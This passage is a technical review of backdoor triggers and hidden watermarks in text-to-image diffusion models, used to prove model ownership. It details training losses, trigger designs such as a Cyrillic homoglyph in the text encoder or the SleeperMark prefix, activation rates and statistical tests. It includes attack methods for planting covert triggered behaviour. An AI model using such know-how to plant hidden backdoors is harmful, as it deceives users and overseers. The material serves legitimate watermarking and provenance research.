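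A change of subject is less likely than a change of style to happen by chance, since few models draw a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. However, it works only with prompts that name the right subject, and a customer who asks for a dog and gets a cat will notice that something is wrong.

### Tests on newer models

Later work has tried similar signatures on other models, nearly always as attacks. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, compared nine published attacks on diffusion models and sorted the visual results into five classes:

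- ImageFix: the model returns one fixed picture.
- ImagePatch: the model adds a fixed pattern to part or all of the picture.
- ObjectAdd: the model adds an extra object and keeps the rest of the scene.
- ObjectRep: the model replaces one object with another.
- StyleAdd: the model draws the scene in a particular style.

For triggers in the prompt, a single loss describes all five:

L = Σ ‖M̂(τ_tr(y), ε) − π_S(M(τ_tar(y), ε))‖²

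In the formula, M is the original model and M̂ the one with the backdoor, and both start from the same noise ε. The function τ_tr adds the trigger to the prompt y, while τ_tar rewrites the prompt to describe the desired result. π_S can change the original model's picture using a set of images S that the trainer supplies. For a style, τ_tar adds the style words and π_S does nothing. For a fixed picture, π_S replaces the original model's picture with the supplied image. A fixed picture or a patch therefore needs material from outside the model, while a style or a change of subject does not.

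Lin and colleagues then repeated the two methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.0 and got results quite different from those of 2023. The style appeared in 91.3% of triggered images on v1.5 and 89.8% on v2.0, but the change from dog to cat worked in only 40.3% on v1.5 and 8.3% on v2.0. Images triggered to change style kept the rest of the prompt's content about 91% of the time.

It is hard to tell what caused the difference. Lin and colleagues used other versions of the model and smaller training batches. They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to judge the results, whereas Zhai and colleagues had trained a classifier for each signature. The retest does show that style signatures don't always have the low activation rates found in 2023. Changing the subject now looks less dependable than changing the style.

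#### Signatures in the text encoder

*Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains a backdoor into the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and leaves the denoiser unchanged. The model has three text encoders: CLIP-L, CLIP-G and the much larger T5-XXL. The trigger replaces a Latin "o" in the prompt with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

The method resembles Style-Backdoor, except that the frozen copy is a text encoder. For a triggered prompt, the encoder in training learns to produce the vectors that the frozen encoder gives for the target prompt, such as the same caption with a style description added. For a normal prompt, it learns to keep matching the frozen encoder:

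L = −E[ cos(E_s(v), E_t(v)) ] − β · E[ cos(E_s(v ⊕ t), E_t(y_t)) ]

E_s is the encoder being trained, E_t is the frozen one, v is a normal prompt, v ⊕ t is the prompt with the trigger, and y_t is the target prompt. The cosine (cos) equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The weight β is 0.9. When a prompt contains the trigger, the denoiser receives the vectors for the target prompt, such as "oil painting", and generates an image in that style.

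Chen and colleagues trained each encoder separately and tested every combination to find out which ones a given signature needs. CLIP-G alone was enough to replace a dog with another object. A style needed both CLIP encoders, and replacing the entire prompt needed all three. With LoRA, the style signature appeared in 100% of triggered images and the change of object in 99%. The unmarked model produced neither. The FID was 24.29 with the style and 24.78 with the changed object, compared with 24.46 for the unmarked model. Changing an action was harder. A trigger meant to turn "pointing" into physical contact between two figures worked 77% of the time.

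These activation rates are far higher than those of Zhai and colleagues. They were measured on a newer model, and the adapter for a style has only about 8 million parameters. But the style test used just 50 captions, so it could have missed a low rate of chance matches in the unmarked model.

A more serious drawback for an owner is that the backdoor is in the text encoders, which Chen and colleagues describe as modules that people usually plug into a pipeline unchanged. Someone who copied the model could remove the signature by restoring the standard encoders while keeping the denoiser. A match would also show only that the suspect service uses the marked encoders. The method of Zhai and colleagues puts the signature in the denoiser itself.

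In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), triggered prompts produced a chosen target concept in at least 99.8% of cases on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with every random seed tested. In a run on SDXL, a larger model in the same family, the rate was 100%. Chen and colleagues also report that an earlier attack, TWIST, turned a dog into a cat on FLUX through one of the model's two text encoders.

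#### No ownership test so far

No published ownership test appears to have used a style or a change of subject. The two watermarks that Qi and colleagues tested in 2026 rely on a stored picture or on decoded bits, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of one in a million. No comparable threshold seems to exist for a style. The activation rates above show that training can plant a style, but they don't measure how often an unrelated model would pass the same test.

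### Attaching a logo to a new word

A company logo would be easier to attribute than a general style, and a model can learn to draw one from a few pictures. Personalisation methods teach a model a particular object, such as someone's dog, from about six photographs and a new name such as "[V] dog". *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu et al., 2023) describes a backdoor made by deliberately pairing the name with the wrong pictures. If the photographs for "[V] car" all show one particular dog, the model learns to draw that dog when a prompt contains "[V] car".

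Huang and colleagues also propose that a company could use a trigger to show that a model is its own. Before releasing the model, company X would train it to associate the word "[X]" with pictures of the company's logo. If another firm later passed the model off as its own, company X could prompt it with "a photo of a [X]" and get the logo. Huang and colleagues point out that the image has to identify the owner. A trigger that turns a "beautiful car" into a dog doesn't show whose model it is, whereas "[X] car" could produce cars that carry X's logo. They describe this as a scenario and report no experiment with a logo.

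Huang and colleagues' experiments with everyday objects show what to expect from the two main personalisation methods. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary and learns a vector for it, leaving the denoiser unchanged. DreamBooth uses the existing dictionary and trains the denoiser. The researchers used four to six pictures of each object and generated 100 images per test. An image counted as a success if CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored it as closer to the planted object than to the one in the prompt.

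Textual Inversion succeeded in an average of 99.3% of cases across 15 objects and two triggers. Huang and colleagues compare this with 69.4% for the earlier method of Zhai and colleagues, the average of its two results for changed subjects. The comparison is uneven because Zhai and colleagues tested general categories in varied captions, while Huang and colleagues used one short prompt, either "A photo of a [V] car" or "A photo of a [V] fridge".

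DreamBooth was less consistent. It scored 89% or better for "[V] fridge", but its results for "[V] car" ranged from 44% for a bowl to 100%. It also badly damaged the model's ordinary output. When prompted for a plain backpack, the DreamBooth models produced a recognisable one only 9% of the time on average, and for a dog the figure was 43%. The unmarked model scored at least 94% for every object in that test, and the Textual Inversion models averaged 99% or more. Huang and colleagues explain that "[V] dog" already leads the denoiser towards dogs, so training it to draw a car instead creates a conflict. Cars with a logo might cause less conflict, because "[X] car" would still produce a car.

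Both methods therefore have drawbacks for an owner. Textual Inversion is reliable and does not harm normal images, but it stores the signature in a dictionary entry outside the denoiser, so a copy that uses the standard dictionary would not respond to "[X]". DreamBooth stores the signature in the denoiser, which a thief is more likely to keep, but it degrades normal images more than most owners would accept.

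A single new word used as a trigger can also affect more prompts than the owner intended. After Huang and colleagues trained "[V]" on a particular drinks can, the prompt "[V] car" produced cars with a texture similar to the can's. They recommend a trigger of several words that the dictionary stores as one new entry. When they used "[V] dog" as the trigger for the can, neither "dog" nor "[V] can" produced it.

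### When the style is the trigger

Some papers study the reverse case, where a style in the input sets off the backdoor. *Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that redraw an existing picture. If the uploaded picture is in the chosen style, which in the main test is that of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the model returns a fixed target image. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the Style-Backdoor of Zhai and colleagues, where the style is the output.

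Zhang and colleagues found it difficult to use a style as a trigger. When they trained the backdoor at every noise level, the model produced the target image for any input. A picture's style is barely visible at high noise levels, and the model apparently responded to the noise itself as the trigger. They solved this by training the backdoor only at low noise levels, where the style is still recognisable. Their attack, Gungnir, reached an activation rate of 61.5%, below the 90% or more they list for three earlier attacks. They tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1 and on Realistic Vision v4.0.

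This design helps an attacker because the uploaded picture contains nothing suspicious, but it would make a poor signature for an owner. Zhang and colleagues found that a text prompt asking for the trigger style also activates the backdoor, so anyone who wanted a picture in the style of Van Gogh could get the planted image.

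## Can the signature be an anomaly too faint to see?

An oil painting in place of a photograph attracts less attention than a QR code, but a customer can still see the difference. An owner can make the signature less noticeable by making the change fainter. Signatures range from an artefact such as a logo in the corner, which anyone can check by eye, to a slight regularity across the whole picture, which only the owner's decoding software can find.

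A change too faint to see may still carry a message, because software can combine many small traces. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the latent image has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers in all. A 48-bit message could therefore use about 340 numbers per bit. Suppose a bit shifts each of its 340 numbers by a tenth of a standard deviation. That shift would be hard to detect in any single number. But if the numbers vary independently, their average varies about 18 times less than any one of them, so the same shift is nearly two standard deviations of the average. Real decoders are neural networks that learn their own rule, but they can also benefit from combining many small shifts.

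SleeperMark, by Wang and colleagues, hides a 48-bit message in this way, but only when the prompt begins with the trigger `*[Z]&`.

### Turning a message into a fixed offset

Training has two stages. The first leaves the denoiser alone and trains two small networks: a secret encoder, which turns a message into a pattern, and a secret decoder, which reads the message back. One training step goes as follows:

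1. The program takes a photograph x and a random 48-bit message m.
2. The image encoder compresses the photograph into a latent image z. The secret encoder turns the message into an offset δ, a grid of numbers of the same size.
3. The program adds the two, and the image decoder expands the sum z + δ into a marked picture x_w.
4. The image encoder compresses the marked picture again, and the secret decoder produces an estimate m′ of the message from the result.

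The loss is

L = BCE(m, m′) + 10 · MSE(x, x_w) + 0.25 · LPIPS(x, x_w)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises wrong bits. MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures. LPIPS compares features that an image-recognition network finds in them, which better matches how different they look to a person. A stronger pattern makes the message easier to read but increases the other two terms, so training produces a pattern of intermediate strength.

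The offset for a given message is the same in every picture. A pattern that adapted to each picture would be harder to see, but Wang and colleagues point to earlier findings that diffusion models learn a consistent pattern more easily. WatermarkDM, the QR-code design, trains a model to memorise one picture as it would any other concept. Wang and colleagues expected later training on new subjects to disturb a fixed offset less, because the offset is unrelated to what the picture shows.

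The secret decoder reads the message from the latent image. Wang and colleagues also trained a version that read it from the pixels, but this left more noticeable artefacts. They suggest that the image decoder, which sits between the offset and the pixels, makes the message harder to extract, so training produces a stronger pattern to compensate.

### Training the denoiser to add the offset

The owner now chooses one message, and its offset δ stays the same from then on. In the second stage, the denoiser learns to add δ to its own pictures when the prompt begins with the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images that the original model generated from a public collection of prompts, so an owner does not need the original training data.

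The loss compares estimates of the finished latent image. The program can calculate such an estimate at any step by taking the estimated noise out of the noisy latent z_t:

ẑ_θ(y) = ( z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) ) / √a_t

Let ẑ_F be the same estimate from the frozen copy, y an ordinary prompt, and y_tr that prompt with the trigger in front. The loss has three parts:

L(θ) = E[ η · w_1(t) · ‖ẑ_θ(y_tr) − (ẑ_F(y_tr) + δ)‖² + w_2(t) · ‖ẑ_θ(y_tr) − ẑ_F(y_tr)‖² + ‖ẑ_θ(y) − ẑ_F(y)‖² ]

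- The part with w_1 trains the model to answer a triggered prompt with the frozen copy's picture plus the offset.
- The part with w_2 trains it to answer a triggered prompt with the frozen copy's picture and no offset.
- The last part trains it to match the frozen copy on ordinary prompts, at every noise level.

The weights w_1 and w_2 decide which target counts for a triggered prompt at a given step:

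w_1(t) = 1 / (1 + e^((t − 250)/100)),  w_2(t) = 1 − w_1(t)

Generation starts at about t = 1,000, where the image is almost pure noise, and ends at t = 0. The weight w_1 rises from below 0.01 at t = 750 to 0.08 at t = 500, 0.5 at t = 250 and 0.92 at the end. The model therefore learns to add the offset mainly in the late steps, when little noise remains.

Wang and colleagues chose the late steps because the estimate of the finished picture is more accurate there. In the formula for ẑ_θ, an error in the noise estimate is multiplied by √(1 − a_t)/√a_t, which is large when the latent image is mostly noise and close to zero at the end. The early steps also settle the layout and the main subject, so a change there could alter the scene. When Wang and colleagues moved the midpoint of the weights above t = 250, the message became only slightly easier to read, and the pictures differed noticeably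 more from those of the original model.

The factor η balances the strength of the message against changes to the picture. For Stable Diffusion it is only 0.02. Since the two parts for triggered prompts have different targets, the best estimate lies between them, at the frozen copy's picture plus a fraction of the offset:

η · w_1 / (η · w_1 + w_2)

This comes to about 2% of the offset at t = 250 and 20% at the end, so no single step has to add all of it. Each step starts from a latent image that already contains what earlier steps added, so the offset can presumably build up. That would fit the finding that more generation steps gave more correct bits, with 95.4% correct after 15 steps, 99.2% after 50 and 99.8% after 100.

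Wang and colleagues first trained mostly on low noise levels, which taught the model the message quickly but left visible artefacts in triggered pictures. They then trained on all noise levels equally, and the artefacts gradually disappeared. They changed only the attention layers in the second half of the U-Net, where the network scales its internal picture back up. Training the attention layers in the first half also planted the message, but ordinary pictures then differed considerably from the original model's.

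### The cost to ordinary images

Wang and colleagues compared SleeperMark with WatermarkDM and with AquaLoRA, a 2024 method that hides a 48-bit message in every picture. They trained all three into Stable Diffusion v1.4 and calculated the FID from 30,000 images.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | DreamSim distance from the unmarked model | Detection rate at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 16.24 | – | – |
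| SleeperMark | 16.72 | 0.108 | 99.9% |
| AquaLoRA | 16.86 | 0.176 | 98.0% |
| WatermarkDM | 19.07 | 0.279 | 88.3% |

FID would not show that a model now draws a different picture for the same prompt and starting noise. The DreamSim distance does. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, trained this measure on human judgements of about 20,000 sets of three images. People saw a reference image and two variants, and chose the variant that looked more like the reference. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) gives the formula:

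D(I_1, I_2) = 1 − (e_1 · e_2) / (‖e_1‖ ‖e_2‖)

Here e_1 and e_2 are the feature vectors that the trained networks extract from the two images. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. Fu and colleagues found that the distance is most sensitive to foreground objects and content, but is also affected by colour and layout. It is therefore useful for checking whether a marked model still generates the same scene, but probably less useful for detecting a faint texture.

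By both measures, SleeperMark changed the model much less than WatermarkDM did. Its distance of 0.108 is still well above zero, even though the comparison used prompts without the trigger. Stable Signature, which retrains only the image decoder, scored 0.017 in the same test. A customer would hardly notice the change, because nobody sees the original and watermarked models' pictures side by side.

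The result for WatermarkDM may be worse than it had to be. Wang and colleagues weighted its penalty on changes to the model at 10^-7, whereas Zhao and colleagues had settled on 10^-3. If the two weights are on the same scale, the weaker penalty would explain part of the damage. They may not be, for example if one program averages the changes and the other adds them up.

#### A model without a latent space

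Wang and colleagues also marked DeepFloyd-IF, which works on pixels. It generates a small picture and then enlarges it in two stages, to 16 times the width and height. A faint pattern in the small picture would be hard to preserve through both enlargements, so they trained the first enlarging network rather than the one that generates the small picture. The offset is easier to see in pixels than in a latent image. To limit this, they added a critic, a network that learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, and trained the secret encoder to make the critic's task harder.

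With SleeperMark, the FID rose from 12.91 to 13.03, and 96.4% of the bits were correct. The DreamSim distance was 0.018, compared with 0.255 for WatermarkDM, partly because WatermarkDM changed the network that draws the small picture, which determines most of the content, and SleeperMark did not. The traces in triggered pictures were more visible than with Stable Diffusion.

### Reading the message from altered images

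On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the secret decoder read 99.24% of the bits correctly, or about one wrong bit in every three pictures. A service may compress or resize images before delivering them, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test with altered pictures.

| Change to the picture | Correct bits | Detection rate at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 98.0% | 99.6% |
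| Blur over 3 by 3 pixels | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Reduction to half size and back | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Brightness changed by up to 20% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Random noise | 91.7% | 88.9% |

Changes to contrast, saturation and sharpness left at least 98.8% of the bits correct. Noise did the most harm. With a standard deviation of a tenth of the range from black to white, which makes a picture visibly grainy, it caused the decoder to misread an average of four bits in 48, and about one picture in nine fell below the detection threshold.

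The secret decoder could still read the message in altered pictures, although it had not trained on any. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the latent space, where both the offset and the decoder operate. Compression and blur mostly affect fine pixel detail, much of which the image encoder discards. Alterations can badly damage messages hidden by DwtDctSvd, an older method that writes bits into a finished picture. All its bits were correct in unaltered pictures, but only 82% were correct after JPEG compression and 64% after noise, where guessing would give 50%.

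These changes are fairly mild and don't include cropping. The offset has a fixed place on the latent grid, so it might be harder to read in a picture that a service has cropped or shifted. An owner who expects such edits should test them before release.

The operator of a suspect service also chooses the settings for generating images, and the owner may not know them. Wang and colleagues tried six samplers, the procedures that remove the noise step by step, and between 96.5% and nearly 100% of the bits were correct. They also varied the guidance scale, which sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. Lowering it from 7.5 to 5 reduced the share of correct bits to 96.7%, because the trigger is part of the prompt and loses influence along with the other words.

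### The price of a longer message

SleeperMark's 48 bits allow about 280 trillion different messages, more than enough to give every licensee a separate one. Longer messages come at a price, as Zhao and colleagues found when they varied the length of the string of bits that they hid in the training pictures of their small models. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, the results were:

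| Length of the string | FID of the marked training pictures | FID of the generated pictures | Correct bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No string | 0 | 1.97 | – |
| 4 bits | 0.51 | 2.42 | 99.9% |
| 16 bits | 1.65 | 3.60 | 99.9% |
| 64 bits | 4.34 | 6.84 | 99.9% |
| 128 bits | 5.36 | 7.97 | 90.3% |

The first FID column compares the training pictures before and after embedding the string. A longer string changes them more, and because the model learns from these altered pictures, its output also differs more from the originals. At 128 bits, the string also became harder to read.

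Longer strings made the CIFAR-10 pictures blurred and blotchy. In pictures of human faces, some features changed, and in a collection of animal faces and in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the subject could change even though generation started from the same noise. Zhao and colleagues expect larger pictures to have more room for a hidden string, and the human faces, at 64 by 64 pixels, were damaged less than the CIFAR-10 pictures. But resolution cannot be the only factor, because at 128 bits the animal faces shifted by 8.55 points of FID and the human faces by 4.79, although both sets have the same resolution.

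The embedded string was hard to disturb. The decoder still read about 87% of the bits correctly with half of each picture masked. It read more than 99.6% correctly when the researchers added enough noise to the generated human faces to ruin them, raising the FID above 200.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at when the string appears during generation, which took 18 steps. The decoder did no better than guessing at step 2, but it read 65% of the bits correctly at step 3, 89% at step 5 and 99.5% at step 8. Most of the rise therefore came after the first rough version of the picture but before the halfway point, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as happening in the last few steps and conclude that the string is mainly in the fine detail. This suggests that SleeperMark concentrates on the last quarter of the noise scale by design, and not because hidden messages have to appear so late.

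A trigger mostly avoids this problem, because ordinary pictures do not have to carry the message. AquaLoRA is a more direct comparison than CIFAR-10, since both methods put 48 bits into the same model. AquaLoRA marks every picture, and Wang and colleagues found visible purple artefacts in its output for ordinary prompts.

#### Choosing a new message for each picture

Changing SleeperMark's message requires retraining the denoiser. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* uses a private vocabulary of watermark words, tested on Stable Diffusion v1.5, that lets a service choose a different message for each picture, such as one identifying the customer who requested it. Twelve of these words follow the trigger, and each encodes four bits.

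During training, the program adds the offset for a random message to a picture, then adds noise. It gives the result to the model being trained, along with the words for that message. The frozen copy receives the same picture with the same noise but no offset. The model learns to match the frozen copy's noise estimate, so it treats the offset as part of the picture and leaves it in when it removes the noise.

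The decoder read 97.9% of the bits correctly, and 90.1% after common image processing. The pictures differed from the unmarked model's by an LPIPS of 0.319, compared with 0.283 for AquaLoRA in the same test. The FID was 71.3, which isn't comparable to SleeperMark's 16.7 because the reference images came from the unmarked model rather than photographs. AquaLoRA's FID was 69.9 by this method and 16.9 in Wang and colleagues' test.

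Even how the bits are divided into words affects quality. With four words of 12 bits each, there were 4,096 different words to learn. Each appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, and the decoder did no better than guessing. With 48 words of one bit each, the decoder got 93.4% of the bits right, but the long prefix changed the pictures more than any other division did.

### Visible or hidden?

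A judge can check a logo or a QR code without trusting any software from the owner. A business customer who wants to know which model a service runs could do the same if the owner disclosed the trigger.

With SleeperMark, the judge would see an ordinary picture and a list of 48 bits that the owner's private decoder had produced from it. A dishonest owner could train a decoder that gives the right message for any picture. The judge would therefore want to see what the decoder returns for pictures from unrelated models, and proof that the owner fixed the decoder, the trigger and the message before the dispute. A cryptographic commitment would provide that proof. Handing over the decoder is also risky, because anyone who has it can alter a copied model and check whether the message is still there. An owner would do better to give it to a neutral expert than to the other side.

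Hidden signatures do not necessarily hold more information than visible ones. A 20-character web address takes about 160 bits, which fit in a QR code because the code can fill the whole picture. A hidden message has to share the picture with everything the prompt describes, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it quickly runs out of room.

The main argument for a hidden signature is that people who watch the service's images are unlikely to notice it. Qi and colleagues generated images from the same prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much their variety changed. The change was 93.3% for WatermarkDM, whose trigger always produces the same picture, and 2.45% for SleeperMark. Because this test measures only variety, it would also miss a small logo or other visible mark that left the rest of the picture free to vary. The trigger can also still stand out in the prompt. A test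 for out-of-place words gave both methods' triggers a suspicion score above 95%, which is why Qi and colleagues developed a signature without a trigger that a trusted authority checks in the model's weights.

Someone who compares many triggered pictures might also find the pattern itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves traces because the offset is always the same. An offset that varied with each picture's content would be better hidden, but they expect it to be harder to train.

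Triggering a faint signature by accident does even less harm than triggering a style signature, because the image looks normal. SleeperMark's message also lasted much longer under fine-tuning than WatermarkDM's signature picture.

An owner could plant a visible signature and a hidden message in one model, with separate triggers. The hidden message would suit routine checks of suspect services, because the operator would see only ordinary pictures. The owner could keep the visible signature for a test in front of a judge, without having to use its trigger before then. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has carried three visible signatures at once with little loss of quality, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested the two kinds together.

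## How strong is the evidence when the signature appears?

A logo or a 48-bit message from a suspect model is evidence only if an unrelated model would be unlikely to produce it. An owner can test this, with the null hypothesis that the suspect model is unrelated to the owner's model. The owner calculates a score from the suspect model's images and rejects the null hypothesis if the score reaches a threshold that unrelated models almost never reach.

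The test can flag an unrelated model as a copy (a false positive) or fail to flag an actual copy (a missed detection). A higher threshold makes false positives rarer but missed detections more common. To reduce both, the owner needs more images or a signature that is rarer in other models.

The chance that an accused service is innocent depends on how many of the tested services run a copy of the model, as well as on the test's false positive rate. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 services, five of which run a copy, and the test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. It will flag about ten unrelated services along with the five copies, so about two in three accusations will be wrong. With a false positive rate of one in a million, the same search would be very unlikely to produce a false accusation.

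### How each kind of signature is scored

When the signature is a fixed picture, the usual score is SSIM, which measures the structural similarity between the suspect model's image and the stored target. Wang and colleagues tested WatermarkDM, the QR-code design, by entering its trigger 5,000 times with different starting noise and counting the images whose SSIM passed a threshold.

For a logo or patch, the score should cover only the area where the mark belongs, as it did in Ong and colleagues' work, because a score for the whole image would depend mostly on the rest of the scene.

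A style has no stored copy to compare images with, so the owner needs a classifier like those of Zhai and colleagues. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports more than 98% accuracy for a classifier trained in much the same way. A suspect model's score is the number of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the style.

For a hidden message, the score is the number of decoded bits that match the owner's.

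### Worked example: 48 matching bits

SleeperMark's message has 48 bits. If an image does not contain it, each decoded bit should match the owner's by luck half the time, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least k matches is then

P(k or more) = Σ C(48, i) / 2^48, for i from k to 48

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 48. For k = 41, the sum covers every message that differs from the decoded one in at most seven bits. There are 87,825,941 of these among about 281 trillion possible messages, so the chance is 3.1 × 10^-7. For k = 40, it is 1.7 × 10^-6. An owner who wants fewer than one false positive in a million images must therefore require 41 matches, or 85% of the bits.

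The same formula can estimate missed detections. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaces the one-half with the share of bits that the decoder reads correctly from marked images, and assumes that errors in different bits are independent. For SleeperMark, that share is 99.24%, so the formula predicts that about three marked images in a billion would have fewer than 41 matching bits. Wang and colleagues measured a detection rate of 99.9%, or about one miss in a thousand. The errors must therefore cluster in a few badly marked images. An owner should measure the rate of missed detections directly and use several images, so that one bad image does not decide the result.

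### Worked example: a style in 20 images

The best of the style signatures that Zhai and colleagues trained, a black and white photo, appeared in 75.7% of triggered images. Suppose the owner sends 20 triggered prompts and counts the black and white results. The number of hits needed depends on q, the share of images in which an unrelated model would show the style. The owner looks for the smallest k for which

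Σ C(20, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(20 − i), for i from k to 20

is below one in a million. If q is 5%, nine hits are enough, and a copy with the 75.7% activation rate will reach nine more than 99.9% of the time. If q is 30%, the owner needs 17 hits, and the copy will reach 17 only about 25% of the time.

| Activation rate | Rate in unrelated models | Images | Hits needed | Chance of detecting a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
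| 75.7% | 5% | 20 | 9 | 99.9% |
| 75.7% | 30% | 20 | 17 | 25% |
| 75.7% | 30% | 50 | 32 | 98% |
| 40.3% | 0.1% | 20 | 4 | 99% |

The last row uses the activation rate that Lin and colleagues measured for the change from dog to cat on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and assumes that an unrelated model produces a cat for one in a thousand dog prompts. This signature appears in fewer than half of triggered images, but it is a far better test than a style that appears in 76% of triggered images and 30% of images from unrelated models. A signature's rarity in unrelated models matters as much as its activation rate, but most papers on backdoors report only the activation rate.

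Testing more images can make up for a common style, as the third row shows, but only if the owner knows how common the style is. Suppose the owner assumes that unrelated models draw black and white photos 5% of the time, and sets the threshold at nine hits. An unrelated model that draws them 30% of the time will reach nine hits in about 11% of tests, while the owner calculated a false positive rate of 0.2 in a million.

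### Where does "one in a million" come from?

The style example assumes that the owner knows the rate in unrelated models. In practice, the owner has to estimate it, and a very low rate is hard to estimate by counting. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent images is (1 − r)^n, which equals 5% when r is about 3/n. An owner who sees no false positives in n images can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 images, that is 0.03%, or 300 in a million. Showing by counting that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million images with no false positives.

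Published tests set this threshold in two ways, and WatermarkDM is an example of the first. Wang and colleagues chose its SSIM threshold "empirically", which Qi and colleagues describe as scoring clean images and picking a value that keeps false positives below one in a million. With fewer than three million images, that rate has to be extrapolated from the observed scores to rarer ones. It may still be correct, because few unrelated pictures look like a QR code.

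For SleeperMark, Wang and colleagues used the coin-toss formula, which doesn't require counting false positives but is valid only if the bits behave like coin tosses. When they checked this on 10,000 real photographs, each of the 48 bits came out as 1 about half the time, and the bits showed little correlation with each other. However, a suspect model returns generated images, possibly in a single style, and the decoder might favour certain bit values for them. If each bit matched the owner's message 60% of the time, the chance of at least 41 matches would rise from 0.3 to 127 in a million.

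### Many images from one model

Wang and colleagues' null hypothesis is that an individual image does not contain the message. To test a model, they average the results over a set of triggered images, and they also use the share of images that pass the threshold as a measure for the whole model. An accusation, however, concerns a model, so the false positive rate that matters is the share of unrelated models that the test would flag. Testing many images from one model does little to establish that rate.

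In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine a test that treats a model's low error on one particular text as evidence that the model was trained on it. In their example, half of all models that never saw the text have a low error on it by chance in training, though none has a low error on other unseen texts. The test would give a false positive for half of these models. But an investigator who had only one model and checked the test on thousands of other unseen texts would find no false positives.

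Image signatures can fail in the same way. A trigger might happen to push one unrelated model towards black and white in nearly every image, so 20 matches from that model should count as one coincidence rather than 20 independent pieces of evidence.

The same mistake can arise when an owner adds up bits across images. Ten images give 480 bits, and if all of them were independent, requiring 293 matches (61%) would keep the false positive rate below one in a million. But if an unrelated model's images all decode to the same 48 bits, only 48 bits are independent, and 30 matches among them are enough to pass because each is counted ten times. This happens by chance 5.6% of the time.

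### A secret drawn at random

Zhang, Das and colleagues also offer a solution. If the owner draws the secret at random from a list of alternatives, the draw itself provides the randomness for the test, and the owner needs no assumptions about how unrelated models behave. For a given model, the owner ranks all the alternatives by how strongly the model responds to them. An unrelated model had no way of knowing which one the owner drew, so the chance that the real secret is among the top k is at most

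k / |X|

where |X| is the number of alternatives. This holds even for a very unusual model.

The coin-toss formula is exact for a hidden message if the owner draws all 48 bits at random and trains the decoder without reference to them. Even if an unrelated model's images decode to a strange string, or to the same string every time, each bit of the secret message has an even chance of matching that string, so the false positive rate is 3.1 × 10^-7 for the model as a whole. To use several images, the owner can take a majority vote on each bit and compare the resulting string with the message once. The guarantee would not apply to a message that the owner picked for its meaning, such as the first six letters of a company name.

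If the signature is a style, such as black and white images, the owner can draw the trigger at random from a list of 100 similar strings and later test the suspect model with all of them. If the real trigger produces more black and white images than any of the other 99 strings, the chance of a coincidence is at most 1%. Lowering that chance to one in a million would take a list of a million strings with one trigger, or three signatures whose triggers are each drawn from a separate list of 100 (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). At 20 images per string, testing all three lists would take 6,000 images. This is affordable on many services, but the operator might notice so many odd prompts.

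The draw has to happen before the test, and the owner has to be able to prove that it did, which a commitment can help with. An owner who could choose the trigger afterwards could try many of them. If each trigger has a 1% chance of passing by luck, an owner who tries 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. The owner should also fix the prompts, the number of images and the threshold in advance, because stopping as soon as the count looks good also raises the chance of passing by luck.

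### Prompts with and without the trigger

A simpler control is to compare images generated from each prompt with and without the trigger. If the trigger has no effect, the style is equally likely to appear in either image. The owner counts only the pairs in which exactly one image shows the style. If there are 20 such pairs and the style is in the triggered image every time, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 2^20, just under one in a million. With a 75.7% activation rate and a 5% rate in ordinary images, about 28 prompts should yield 20 such pairs.

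This test would miss a stolen copy that someone had fine-tuned on black and white photos, because both images in each pair would be black and white.

The comparison shows only that the trigger changes the images. Any unusual string alters a text encoder's output vectors, so the trigger might also change the style of an unrelated model's images. The owner has to try the same trigger on other models to rule that out.

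### Unrelated models for comparison

Models released before the owner planted the signature are the safest for this purpose, because they cannot have inherited it. They may differ from newer models in other ways, so the owner should also include recent models whose origin is well documented.

Language-model researchers have done this on a larger scale. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test, which needs no planted trigger, for whether one model derives from another. The researchers send both models the same random prompts and count how often the next word-piece is identical. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also measure how often the suspected derivative agrees with a set of control models. They report a match only if it agrees significantly more with the supposed parent than with any control.

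In one study of collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the method found 80% to 90% of the derived models. A planted signature should be much more accurate, but tests of image signatures have rarely measured errors across hundreds of models, as this study did.

Nikolić and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data can behave alike without being related, so controls that differ too much from the owner's model make a coincidence look significant. For a style signature, good controls would include models with the same text encoder and models fine-tuned on pictures in that style.

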